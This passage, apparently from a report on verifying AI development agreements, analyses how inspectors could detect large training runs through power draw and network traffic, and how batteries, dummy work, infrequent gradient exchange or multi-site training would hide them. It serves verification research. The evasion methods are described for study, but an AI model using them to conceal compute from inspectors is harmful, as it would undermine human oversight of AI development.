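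The battery acts as a first-order filter with a ten-second time constant, so it weakens a power cycle as much as the rack coolant in the earlier example weakened the heat swing. An 11 MW line from a one-second cycle would shrink to about 0.2 MW, but the example run's nine-second cycle would still leave a line of about 1.6 MW. In the production job that Choukse and colleagues published, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, and the battery would leave about a third of the size of a swing that slow.

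The largest training runs may therefore remain detectable from the grid if their steps last several seconds. The rack filters also weaken random fluctuations at the step frequency, so the line that the steps produce in the power spectrum could still stand out from other variation in the racks' power. But the filters don't reduce noise from pumps, fans and the meter itself, which could hide what remains of the line.

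### Storage for the whole site

An operator can instead install one large system where the site connects to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates such a system, with a battery for slow changes in power and a supercapacitor for fast ones. In the paper's model of a regional grid, the system reduced the frequency swings of every monitored generator by more than 80%, and the largest swing fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. Meta's result comes from a working cluster, so it is better evidence of what operators can achieve today.

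Some control systems focus on the frequencies that could most harm the grid. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes one that targets the grid's natural frequencies while also smoothing the overall load. A training cycle at another frequency might remain easier to see in the power draw.

Site-level storage does not smooth the power swings inside the building. *EasyRider* describes this as a drawback because the swings still strain the internal wiring and power supplies. However, an inspector has more places to detect them.

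### Where to put the meter

Smoothing could make a meter at the grid connection nearly useless for detecting training. The largest training runs cause the largest power swings, so their operators have the most reason to smooth them, and grid companies are starting to require it. A flat reading is therefore poor evidence that a data center is serving inference, whatever the operator's motive.

That argument is convincing for the grid connection, but the inspector can also measure on the chip side of the storage. The power the chips and other equipment draw equals the power from the grid plus whatever the storage supplies. If a site battery flattens the example run perfectly, the grid meter reads a constant 94 MW, while the battery supplies 6 MW during computation and absorbs 24 MW during communication. A meter on the battery's cables would show the full 30 MW swing every nine seconds.

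| Smoothing method | What reaches the grid meter | Where a meter still finds the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Site battery | Little or nothing | Hall switchboards, or the battery's cables |
| Rack battery | Part of a slow cycle, little of a fast one | Inside the rack, between the battery and the chips, or on the battery's cables |
| Rack capacitors alone | Most of the cycle, if the dips last a second or more | Almost anywhere |
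| Dummy work on the chips | Little or nothing | Nowhere, if the dummy work fills the dips completely |

Rack batteries hide a training run's power swings from meters at the hall switchboard as well as at the grid connection. An inspector would therefore need access to the racks, but a sample would be enough, because power draw follows the same pattern in every rack the run uses. If a run used half of the site's racks, the chance that ten randomly chosen racks would include none of them is about one in 1,000.

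The existing meters in these places may be too slow. At Meta's data center, the rack power supplies report a one-second running average, which erases a 1 Hz cycle, and the monitoring system records that average only every few seconds. The better instruments tend to be at the grid connection. Zahedi and colleagues report that Southern Company and Dominion both require permanent power-quality monitoring there, and that Dominion's logs must go back at least 90 days. But instruments at the grid connection measure the power draw after the storage has smoothed it, so they are poorly placed to detect a smoothed training run.

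Dummy work is the hardest method to get around because the chip itself draws steady power, so the inspector can't recover the missing dips by measuring elsewhere on the supply cables. A fast current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might distinguish dummy arithmetic from training by its finer pattern, but the inspector would have to test that on the same chips and software. A cooperative operator could also switch off the dummy work on a few racks for five minutes, and the site would probably stay within its grid limits. Otherwise the inspector needs a different kind of measurement, such as network traffic, because the chips still have to exchange gradients during training.

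## The network traffic of training

Batteries and dummy work can flatten a training run's power draw, but they don't change the data its chips exchange. At the example site, each chip sends about 31 GB of gradients over the network every training step. The amount, timing and endpoints of this data form a recognizable pattern.

### What the chips send in one step

The traffic depends on how engineers have divided the model. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate it by first calculating how much data has to move, then examining how the chosen algorithm moves it between chips. For the gradient, the amount of data is the number of parameters times the bytes per value.

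Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent exchanges. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count four all-reduces per layer across the forward and backward passes. Pipeline traffic runs both ways because each stage sends its results to the next and later receives gradients back.

To estimate the traffic roughly, suppose the example model has 128 layers and passes 25,600 two-byte numbers per token from each layer to the next. Suppose also that engineers split each layer across the eight chips in a server and divide the layers among 16 servers.

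| Exchange | Chips involved | When | Sent by each chip in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The eight chips of one server | Throughout the forward and backward passes | 220 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Matching chips in neighboring stages | Throughout the forward and backward passes | 1 GB |
| Data parallelism | Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies | Near the end of the step | 31 GB |

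Li, Liu and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic in models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. But most of that traffic normally stays inside a server, where a tap would be very difficult to install. *MonkeyTree* (2026) counts only the traffic that enters the data center network. The data-parallel exchange of gradients dominates there, at 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 29.4 times for GPT-3. An inspector who taps only the links between servers therefore misses most of the bytes but records nearly all of the gradient exchange.

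Mixture-of-experts models add an all-to-all exchange, in which any chip in a group may send data to any other. The chips send tokens to the experts before each expert layer and collect the results afterward. In a small model, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the second exchange reversed the first, and that the backward pass repeated both. The amounts of data depend on the input, so nobody can calculate them in advance, but they became more even during training.

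### Why each chip sends its gradient almost twice

A ring all-reduce adds up the gradients by spreading the work evenly across the chips. Sending all the gradients to one chip would be simplest, but at the example site that chip's port would need about four minutes to receive them.

Let N be the number of copies of the model and G the size of the gradient on each chip. The N chips that hold the same part of the model form a ring, and each chip splits its gradient into N equal pieces.

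1. For N − 1 rounds, every chip sends one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own values to it. Each chip then holds the finished sum for one piece.
2. For another N − 1 rounds, the chips pass the finished pieces around until all of them have every piece.

Each chip sends 2(N − 1) pieces of size G/N, so the total is

2(N − 1)/N × G

Each chip sends 1.5 times the size of its gradient when there are four copies of the model, and almost exactly twice the size when there are 781. A chip at the example site holds 7.8 billion parameters, so its gradient takes up 15.6 GB at two bytes per parameter, and it sends about 31 GB. This takes 0.6 seconds at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

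*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about 6.5 microseconds for a very short message between distant machines on a cluster with Nvidia GB200 chips. At that delay per round, the ring's 1,560 rounds add only about 0.01 seconds.

The communication phase of the example run lasts 1.8 seconds, three times the ideal transfer time. The extra time allows for the optimizer update, slow chips and links that run below full speed. Four-byte gradients would double the transfer time.

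Many training programs use a sharded version of the same exchange. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chips first add up the gradients so that each chip holds the sum for one share of the parameters. Each chip then updates only its own share and sends the updated parameters to the others. If each gradient and each parameter takes two bytes, the volume is the same as for an all-reduce. Some systems also divide the stored parameters among the copies and collect them again for each pass, which raises the volume by about half.

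The inspector can use the volume to estimate roughly how many parameters each chip holds, but not how much training the run has done, because the volume doesn't depend on the batch size.

### What a tap would record

Suppose an inspector taps one chip's network port at the example site and records only the volume, timing and endpoints of its traffic. The chip sends about 1 GB of pipeline traffic during the first 7.2 seconds of each step and 31 GB of gradients during the last 1.8 seconds, so about 97% of the data leaves in a fifth of the time. The other ports are busy at the same moments, and each chip sends its gradients to the same partner at every step.

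Measurements from real clusters show the same features. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes training traffic as short, synchronized bursts over a few very fast connections. When one machine is slow, the others alternate between sending at full speed and waiting for it. In the paper's tests, a training step took 0.67 seconds for a DeepSeek-V3 model on 16 servers and 2.95 seconds for Nemotron 3 Ultra on 64 servers.

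The machines in a training run depend closely on one another. Araujo and colleagues describe a production run on 50,000 GPUs at OpenAI in which a faulty optical component briefly interrupted links to three of its machines. The whole run slowed by about 25% for a minute, then recovered.

The sequence of exchanges also repeats. In one training step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 GPUs, Bonato and colleagues counted 202 collective operations per GPU, but only 15 kinds. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzes a real training run on 256 GPUs in which flows overlapped on shared links 65,870 times, in 1,488 distinct patterns.

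*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that an outsider could use these patterns. It describes work with a cloud service that has more than 40,000 GPUs and cannot look inside its customers' training jobs. In a typical recording, traffic peaked at regular intervals and was low or absent in between. Each GPU in a 512-GPU job communicated with only nine of the 64 possible partners on its part of the network.

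Liu and colleagues worked out how customers had divided their models from the traffic alone:

1. They computed a spectrum of each network port's traffic, much as an inspector would with power readings.
2. They grouped ports with similar spectra, since chips in the same position in different copies send data in the same rhythm.
3. They inferred the number of copies from the size of the groups.
4. They put the pipeline stages in order by comparing when each stage's bursts began.

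They used the results to find network faults with 98.2% precision. That figure doesn't measure how well the method identifies training, because they already knew all the jobs were training. Still, they recovered a job's structure without seeing its code, which is harder in some ways than noticing that the job has a rhythm.

These findings match older ones. Slides for an IEEE standards discussion cite 2024 papers on Meta's and Alibaba's training networks for the same features: few connections, large flows, and bursts that repeat with every training step.

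An inspector could also ask the operator how it has divided the model among its chips, then check the answer against the network traffic. Li, Liu and colleagues showed that for models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, this division and the model's design determine which chips communicate and how much they send, so both can be predicted without running the model.

### How often to measure, and where

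Traffic readings taken once a second or less often hide the bursts. Liu and colleagues measured a peak of 15 Gb/s in one-second averages, but they report that the true peaks were close to the ports' full speed. *SAKURAONE* (2026) uses one reading per minute and warns that this smooths out bursts shorter than a second. At the example site, one-minute averages would show a nearly constant 29 Gb/s on every port.

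Ten readings per second, the rate suggested earlier for power meters, would also suit the example run's traffic. At eight bytes per reading, all 100,000 ports would produce about 0.7 TB of data a day. A random sample of 1% of the ports would produce about 7 GB.

The choice of link also affects what a tap can measure. In the OpenAI and Microsoft clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, each connection spreads its packets over many paths, typically more than 100, so a tap between two switches would record a small part of each of many connections. Because the network balances its load, the total traffic on that link should still rise and fall with the training steps, but it would be hard to work out how much data any two chips exchanged.

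A tap where the cable leaves the server is better for identifying communication partners. In these clusters, each port is split into four or eight smaller links that normally carry equal shares of the traffic, so tapping one link would be enough to find the traffic's rhythm.

Reading switch counters is easier than installing new taps, but the counters can combine traffic from several jobs. In the *SAKURAONE* cluster, researchers couldn't attribute a switch's traffic to one training job because another job was using the same part of the network.

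### Is gradient exchange the only flow that serving lacks?

Scher and Thiergart distinguish training from inference mainly by the gradient exchange between copies of the model, and this distinction holds for ordinary serving. Bonato and colleagues' serving traces also had shorter bursts and smaller messages than their training traces. But the serving run they analyzed in most detail used only eight GPUs, so it is weak evidence about large services.

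Serving lacks other training flows besides gradient exchange. In training, neighboring pipeline stages send about the same amount of data in each direction, while in serving the intermediate results only move forward and the last stage returns little more than the chosen token. In mixture-of-experts models, training also repeats the all-to-all exchanges during the backward pass, which serving does not have.

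These backward flows could reveal training even when there is only one copy of the model, and so no exchange between copies. They are much smaller than that exchange, though, and the inspector would have to measure each direction separately. A single copy of the example model on 128 chips would take about 226 days to reach the proposed 10^24-operation limit, so missing such a run for a day matters less than missing one that uses the whole site.

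Serving can cause large transfers between groups of chips when it moves KV caches or new model weights, so such transfers don't prove that training is taking place. Gradient exchange is more distinctive because every copy of the model sends the same amount of data at nearly the same time, then does it again a few seconds later.

### When communication overlaps with computing

Expensive chips sit idle while they wait for the network. In five production models trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the maximum share of step time spent on communication ranged from 20% to 55%, depending on the model. Araujo and colleagues write that operators of large runs try to overlap communication with computing as much as possible.

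If the example run spread its gradient exchange evenly over its backward pass of about 4.8 seconds, each port would carry about 52 Gb/s during that pass and much less during the 2.4-second forward pass. A network tap could therefore record a clear cycle even if the power draw were almost flat.

In practice, the chips often process their share of the batch in many smaller pieces, called micro-batches. The gradient isn't complete until the chips finish the last micro-batch, so there may be little time left to overlap communication with computation.

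Other designs could make the traffic more even over time. *HyGra* (2026) reports that traffic between servers becomes steady once every pipeline stage is busy. A sharded system may also collect parameters during the forward pass, which adds traffic to an otherwise quiet period. The inspector would then have to rely less on the pattern of bursts and pauses, and more on the volume of traffic and on whether each server keeps exchanging data with the same others.

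Runs also differ in how much bandwidth they need. Bonato and colleagues used recordings of real runs to calculate how long each step would take on faster or slower networks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs, cutting the bandwidth from 200 to 100 Gb/s roughly doubled the step time. But for Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 GPUs, varying the bandwidth from 10 to 1,600 Gb/s made almost no difference.

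The Grok-1 result suggests that limiting bandwidth may not reliably prevent training, because a limit that cripples one run may hardly slow another. However, the result covers only one run, and the calculation leaves out congestion, so it gives the shortest possible step time. Grok-1 may also be atypical, since Chaudhary and colleagues reported that such models can spend a lot of time communicating.

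### Training that communicates less

Operators can also send less data. Gradient compression stores each value in fewer bits or sends only the most important values. Other methods let each copy of the model train alone for several hundred steps before the copies combine their changes. DiLoCo is the best known of these.

The table gives the average bandwidth each chip at the example site would need for the exchange between copies. It assumes that steps without an exchange take 7.2 seconds and that, when the copies combine their changes, they send one two-byte value per parameter, or less with compression.

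| Method | Sent by each chip | How often | Average bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31 GB | Every 9 seconds | 28 Gb/s |
| One byte per value | 16 GB | Every 9 seconds | 14 Gb/s |
| One bit per value | 2 GB | Every 9 seconds | 1.7 Gb/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 31 GB | Every 12 minutes | 0.35 Gb/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 31 GB | Every hour | 0.07 Gb/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, one bit per value | 2 GB | Every hour | 0.004 Gb/s |

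Ordinary compression doesn't remove the pattern. Even at one bit per value, the chips exchange 2 GB with the same partners at every step. Infrequent exchange is a much bigger problem for the inspector, because if the chips exchange data only once an hour, a five-minute recording would probably miss the burst.

It also weakens the power signal, because copies that don't wait for one another at every step can drift out of sync. Power and network readings would then fail for the same reason, so an inspector shouldn't treat them as independent checks. The best remaining sign might be the hourly exchange, when all the copies have to communicate at about the same time.

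If an agreement limited each chip to 1 Gb/s outside its group of 128, the ordinary example run would need about 250 seconds to exchange its gradients at each step and would become nearly 30 times slower. A run that exchanged data every 500 steps would lose those 250 seconds only once an hour, slowing it by about 7%. Stopping that run too would require a far lower limit, closer to the bandwidth a chat service needs for its text.

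These figures measure only how much data the chips would send, not how well the model would learn. Infrequent exchange can make training less efficient, and an operator with 100,000 chips on a fast network has little reason to accept that loss. Infrequent exchange is more attractive when the chips are in different places. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

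If 20 such sites trained the example model and combined their changes once an hour, each would send about 3.8 TB per hour. That averages 8.4 Gb/s, which a single fast internet connection can carry. Combining changes at every nine-second step would take about 3,400 Gb/s per site. An inspector who monitors only the network inside one building could therefore mistake part of a large run for a smaller one, and would also need to measure the traffic between sites.

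## Large-model serving whose network traffic resembles training

Operators now often spread one served model over dozens or hundreds of chips, and some of those chips send more data per second than a chip in the example training run. An inspector can therefore no longer tell training from serving by the volume of traffic. A few years ago, it was reasonable to assume that serving sent almost nothing between machines, which would have made gradient exchange easy to recognize.

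### The older assumption

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart wrote that some of the best models fit on about ten chips, and that serving might gain efficiency from groups of up to 128. They compared the traffic of a 128-chip group in training and in serving, using published figures for Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. In training, the group sends 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. In serving, it receives prompts at about 85 KB per second. The training rate is 1.5 million times higher, and their example limit of 1 megabit per second for each group falls between the two.

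The assumption still holds for some services. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports a speed of 271 tokens per second for one user on a single server, and Nvidia lists that model at 1.6 trillion parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* notes that the weights of an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, fit in the memory of two recent GPUs.

But it is often cheaper to serve many people with large groups of chips, which leave each chip more memory for users' conversations, and with separate groups for prefill and decode, which let engineers tune each phase on its own. These designs are now common. Nvidia reports that the two main open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, supported DeepSeek-V4 from its first day, with setups that can exceed 100 GPUs. SemiAnalysis describes a similar setup that combined vLLM with Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating serving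 across machines.

### All-reduces without gradients

Serving also uses all-reduces when engineers split each layer across chips with tensor parallelism. It needs only the two per layer from the forward pass, compared with four per layer in each training step. In the example model, each all-reduce sums a vector of 25,600 two-byte numbers, or 51 KB, across the chips for every token. As in training, this traffic normally stays inside a server.

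Some operators split each layer across more chips to answer faster. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, calls wide tensor parallelism the practical choice when speed for each user matters most. If all 128 chips shared every layer of the example model, each chip would send about 26 MB per token. At 1,000 tokens per second for the whole replica, each chip would send about 26 GB per second, or half its port's capacity. Engineers would probably keep such a group inside one rack with faster links to avoid the delays of an ordinary network.

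An inspector who recognizes an all-reduce therefore hasn't necessarily found training, but the size of the all-reduce is a better clue. With 32 requests in progress, each all-reduce in serving sums 1.6 MB of data, while the gradient all-reduce in training sums 15.6 GB, nearly 10,000 times as much.

Tensor parallelism works poorly for some models. According to vLLM, it would make chips duplicate part of the attention calculation in DeepSeek's models. Operators usually give each chip its own requests for that part, which needs little communication, and divide only the experts among the chips.

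### What the experts exchange

Serving a mixture-of-experts model takes two all-to-all exchanges per expert layer, called dispatch (before the layer) and combine (after it). Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the numbers for a model with 671 billion parameters. Inside the model, a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, and it goes to nine experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

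(1 + 2) bytes × 9 × 7,000 = 189 KB per token per layer

Over 61 layers, that comes to 11.5 MB per token. The same token takes about two bytes as text.

Published accounts of four deployments of DeepSeek-V3 or R1, which share a design, give enough detail to estimate the traffic of a decode chip. According to the most informative, DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in one day in February 2025. At its peak it used 278 servers with 2,224 GPUs, slightly more than the 2,048 GPUs on which DeepSeek had trained V3. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the group sizes as 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode.

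The other three are a 96-chip cluster in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), vLLM's tests on H200 chips, and a benchmark by the cloud company CoreWeave on a single rack. The last column multiplies each chip's output by 11.5 MB:

| Deployment | Chips | Output tokens per second per chip | Estimated expert traffic sent by each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
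| DeepSeek's own service | 2,224 at peak | 1,850 | 21 GB/s |
| LMSYS | 96 | 2,790 | 32 GB/s |
| vLLM | Not given | 2,200 | 25 GB/s |
| CoreWeave | 68 | 6,496 | 75 GB/s, inside one rack |

A chip in the example training run sends 31 GB of gradients every nine seconds, an average of 3.5 GB per second. DeepSeek's decode chips sent about six times as much. The mixture-of-experts version of the example run is a fairer comparison because its steps take only 2.5 seconds. Each of its chips sends an average of 12 GB of gradients per second, which is still less than the rate in any row of the table. Expert exchanges add to that traffic.

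These figures are calculated, and the true traffic could be higher or lower. Many services have a small model draft several tokens ahead, which adds traffic because the large model also processes the drafts that are rejected. Software can reduce traffic by not sending the same token twice to one chip. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* that this at least halves the dispatch traffic when each token uses 16 experts spread over eight chips.

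Newer models send less data per token, but their chips process more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers, 5,120 numbers per token and six routed experts, which works out to 3.7 MB per token in the same number formats. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's software serves it to 64 users per chip at about 250 tokens per second each. At that rate, each chip must send at least 59 GB per second, more than a port at the example site can carry.

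Operators can avoid this problem with racks that have very fast internal links. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, 72 GPUs can each send 900 GB per second to the others, nine times the speed of their network ports. An expert group that fits in the rack does not need to use the network. CoreWeave's 68 chips may have exchanged about 5 TB per second among themselves while producing less than 1 MB of text per second.

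### Moving the KV cache

Disaggregated serving adds a transfer for every request, because the decode chips can't start until they have the KV cache from prefill. The size of the cache depends heavily on the model. The first three figures below come from Zhao and colleagues, and the last from DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash:

| Model | KV cache per token | For a 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
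| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

V4.1-Flash also keeps a small amount of data that doesn't grow with the prompt. One long prompt to the Qwen model produces about as much data as a training chip sends in a step, but the chips in a prefill group split the sending among them.

The rate at which chips produce KV cache matters more to an inspector than the size of one cache. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how fast eight H200 chips produce KV cache from 32,000-token prompts. MiniMax-M2.5, whose attention layers all keep a record of every token, produced 60 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Ring-2.5-1T, a larger model that keeps these records in only one in eight layers, produced 2.6 Gb/s.

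At the MiniMax rate, a 128-chip prefill group would send about 960 Gb/s. Scher and Thiergart calculate 1,050 Gb/s for training Llama 3.1 on 128 chips. The chips and models differ, but the 1.5-million-fold gap has practically disappeared for this kind of serving.

This is a serious problem for the proposed bandwidth limit. Even V4.1-Flash's compact cache is about 400 times the size of the text it represents, so a limit designed for text would be too low for sending the cache between groups. Each group would have to do both prefill and decode, but DeepSeek's decode group alone is too large to fit in a 128-chip group. The operator could still serve models in other ways, but probably at a higher cost.

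In DeepSeek's own service, moving the KV cache added little traffic compared with the experts. If all 608 billion input tokens needed a 70 KB transfer, the total would be 43 petabytes a day, or 0.27 GB per second per chip averaged over the fleet. That is nearly 80 times less than the expert traffic of a decode chip.

Reusing old caches also creates network traffic, even when nobody has sent a new document. *Mooncake* (2024) describes a service that stores old caches in the pooled ordinary memory and disks of its GPU servers and fetches them over the network when the same text comes up again. *CALVO* (2026) predicts that requests that depend mainly on such fetching will become a mainstream workload.

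### Group size and message size

The chips that exchange data in serving still form fairly small groups. DeepSeek's fleet at its peak was large enough for 15 decode groups of 144 chips, and those groups did not need to exchange data with one another at every step. In the example training run, by contrast, the gradient exchange links all 781 copies of the model.

The number of experts roughly limits the size of a serving group. V4.1-Flash has 384 routed experts in each layer, so one expert per chip would make a group of 384, or somewhat more with spare copies of popular experts. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) also gives a reason to keep groups small, warning that spreading prefill over several servers can delay the first token too much.

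A training run small enough to fit inside such a group would need months to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations. KV cache transfers cause more trouble in practice, because any prefill group may send a cache to any decode group. A map of which machines have ever communicated could therefore show the entire fleet as one network, so an inspector has to look for connections that repeatedly carry similar amounts of data.

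Message size is a good way to tell decode from training. When a decode chip sends one token to one expert, the message is about 7 KB, and the reply is 14 KB. In the training run's ring all-reduce, each piece is 20 MB.

Message size works much less well for distinguishing prefill from training, because chips handle thousands of tokens together during prefill. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes a network test in which each chip processed 4,096 tokens at a time. With a batch that size, each chip in a prefill group of 32 would send up to 8 MB to each partner and get 16 MB back, which is close to the size of the gradient pieces sent in training.

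Software can also change the size of messages without changing the work. *FlowKV* (2025) reports that a new layout for the KV cache in memory cut transfer operations per request from 23,469 to one. Message size is probably useful only if the inspector has calibrated it on the operator's current software.

### Direction and rhythm

KV transfers go one way, from prefill to decode. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes each as a separate transfer between two machines. Large, irregular transfers from one set of chips to another, with little traffic coming back, are good evidence of disaggregated serving. Direction doesn't distinguish the expert exchange from training traffic, because every chip both sends and receives, as in a gradient all-reduce.

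Expert groups are also synchronized. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that all the chips must finish an exchange together, so a chip with more work than the others holds up the rest. An inspector therefore can't treat synchronized bursts as proof of training.

The rhythm is much faster in serving, though. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, and each new token requires up to 122 exchanges, two for each layer, which comes to roughly 2,500 exchanges per second. DeepSeek's software also splits the work into two halves, so one half computes while the other communicates. A tap taking ten readings per second would record an almost continuous stream, while the example training run sends 97% of its data in a fifth of each nine-second step.

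The amounts of data sent are also less regular than in a gradient exchange. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) describes how a chip that holds a popular expert receives more than an equal share of the data.

The network traffic of a prefill pool with a steady queue of long prompts most closely resembles the slow rhythm of training. In the Moonshot and Tsinghua measurements, eight chips took 7.4 seconds to process a 128,000-token prompt and produced a 2.4 GB cache. If such prompts were queued and the software sent each cache only after processing the whole prompt, the network would carry a burst every 7.4 seconds. An inspector who only computed the traffic's frequency spectrum could easily mistake these bursts for training.

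Other features would distinguish the pool from a training cluster. Each chip sends about 0.3 GB per burst, a hundredth of what a training chip sends, and the data only go toward decode chips. Separate groups in the pool finish at different times. Prompts also vary in length, from 128 to 128,000 tokens in the Moonshot and Tsinghua test workload. Their system sends each layer's cache while the next layer is computing, which smooths out the bursts. The hardest pool to distinguish from training would be one processing many documents of equal length. In that case, the inspector should check whether separate groups finish at the same time.

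### Following user demand

Unlike training traffic, serving traffic depends on the number of tokens users send and receive. The inspector could compare the site's internal traffic with the text entering and leaving it, and can predict the ratio between them if the model's design is known. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio is about 11.5 MB of expert traffic per token processed.

Caching makes that prediction less exact. In DeepSeek's service, 56% of input tokens were already in the cache, so the prefill chips didn't have to process them again. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) compares rules for deciding which caches to store. On the same workload and a small cluster, transfers between machines ranged from 184 to 394 GiB (gibibytes, slightly larger than gigabytes) per hour, depending on the rule. If a routine software update changed the rule, an inspector who relied on a fixed ratio might suspect training.

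Demand may also vary less over the day than it used to. DeepSeek (2026) charges half price outside peak hours to balance the load, which makes the daily traffic cycle less pronounced.

A better test would use shorter periods. If the operator redirected all requests away from one replica for five minutes, that replica's expert and KV traffic should fall nearly to zero, while a training run's traffic would continue as before. The test needs the operator's cooperation, but users would hardly notice it because other replicas can handle their requests.

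### Weight-sized exchanges between replicas

The most reliable difference is still that training exchanges gradients between copies of the model. In serving, the expert exchange stays inside one copy, and the size of a KV transfer depends on the prompt.

Loading a new model into a serving fleet is the serving activity that is hardest to distinguish from training. At two bytes per parameter, each chip at the example site needs 15.6 GB of weights, exactly the size of its gradient. If the replicas pass the weights along a chain to avoid overloading the storage system, nearly every chip receives 15.6 GB and sends 15.6 GB, always to the same neighbor, at nearly the same time. That is half the traffic of one training step, and a short recording of it could look very much like training.

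The inspector can tell a weight load from a gradient exchange by waiting to see how often the traffic repeats. A service loads new weights when the operator updates the model or starts more replicas, which might happen a few times a day, while the example training run exchanges gradients 400 times an hour. A weight load also sends data one way from a single source, whereas every copy of the model sends data in a gradient exchange.

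Scher and Thiergart's 1-megabit-per-second limit would also hinder serving, because loading Llama 3.1 through it would take about 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Counting repeats is less conclusive when training combines its copies only once an hour. A serving fleet that loads new weights several times a day isn't far from that rate, and reinforcement learning can require much more frequent loads. In those cases, the inspector would need to know where the data came from and whether each replica sent back a similar amount.

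### Where to put the tap

The same features are not equally useful everywhere on the network:

| Tap | Serving traffic it would record | Best sign of training |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside a server or rack | All-reduces and expert exchanges, in large amounts | None that is easy to measure |
| Network port of an eight-chip server | Expert exchanges, KV caches and weight loads | Long bursts that repeat every few seconds, with the same partners and amounts |
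| Links between 72-chip racks | KV caches, weight loads and text, plus the exchanges of larger groups | Volume, and weight-sized exchanges among many racks at once |
| Links between sites | Text, and sometimes KV caches | Exchanges of similar size in both directions, at regular intervals |

On ordinary eight-chip servers, a tap at the network port picks up the heaviest serving traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek's serving system sends all its expert exchanges through these ports, even between chips in the same server. The inspector therefore needs to record when traffic is sent and between which endpoints, as well as its volume.

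Training and serving are easier to tell apart in facilities with 72-chip racks. If each expert group stays inside its rack, serving traffic between racks may fall from more than 20 GB per second per chip to less than 1 GB, even with a large KV cache. The example model needs 128 chips per copy, so training it would still send gradients between racks at an average of 3.5 GB per second per chip. Traffic volume therefore helps distinguish the two again, and the links between racks are probably the best place to measure it in a modern facility, provided the operator doesn't spread expert groups across several racks.

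Traffic volume is least useful for telling training from serving when the traffic runs between sites. In the Moonshot and Tsinghua study's model, which is based on measured speeds, a group of 32 prefill chips sends an average of 13 Gb/s to a decode cluster at another site. That is more than the 8.4 Gb/s calculated earlier for each of 20 sites that train together and combine their changes once an hour. The prefill traffic would flow in one direction with each long request, while the training traffic would flow both ways once an hour.

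## User traffic as evidence of serving

Training and serving can produce similar traffic on a site's internal network, but only serving involves users, so an inspector could look for user traffic on the links between the site and the outside world. Heavy user traffic is good evidence of serving, but light traffic is much weaker evidence of training, because a busy service can send little data for several ordinary reasons.

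### What the external link shows

Without reading any messages, a tap on the external link can measure the volume of traffic, the number of connections, the timing of packets, the ratio of data in to data out, and how these change over the day. *Whisper Leak* (2025) notes that TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, leaves packet sizes and timing visible.

In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with several companies' models. An exchange had four stages: a handshake to set up the connection, an upload of the prompt, a nearly silent wait while the model worked, and the response. Streamed text arrived in bursts with a median gap of 10 milliseconds, while text sent all at once looked like an ordinary file download. The number of connections was only a rough guide to the number of users, because a web browser opened several connections for the same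 prompt that a program calling the model directly sent over one.

These patterns can be distinctive enough to identify which model is responding. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models that they ran themselves. Their classifier used only the size, direction and timing of packets, and it identified the right model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across the ten. They assumed that an observer can separate each exchange from the others, which is realistic only where users' connections reach the tap separately.

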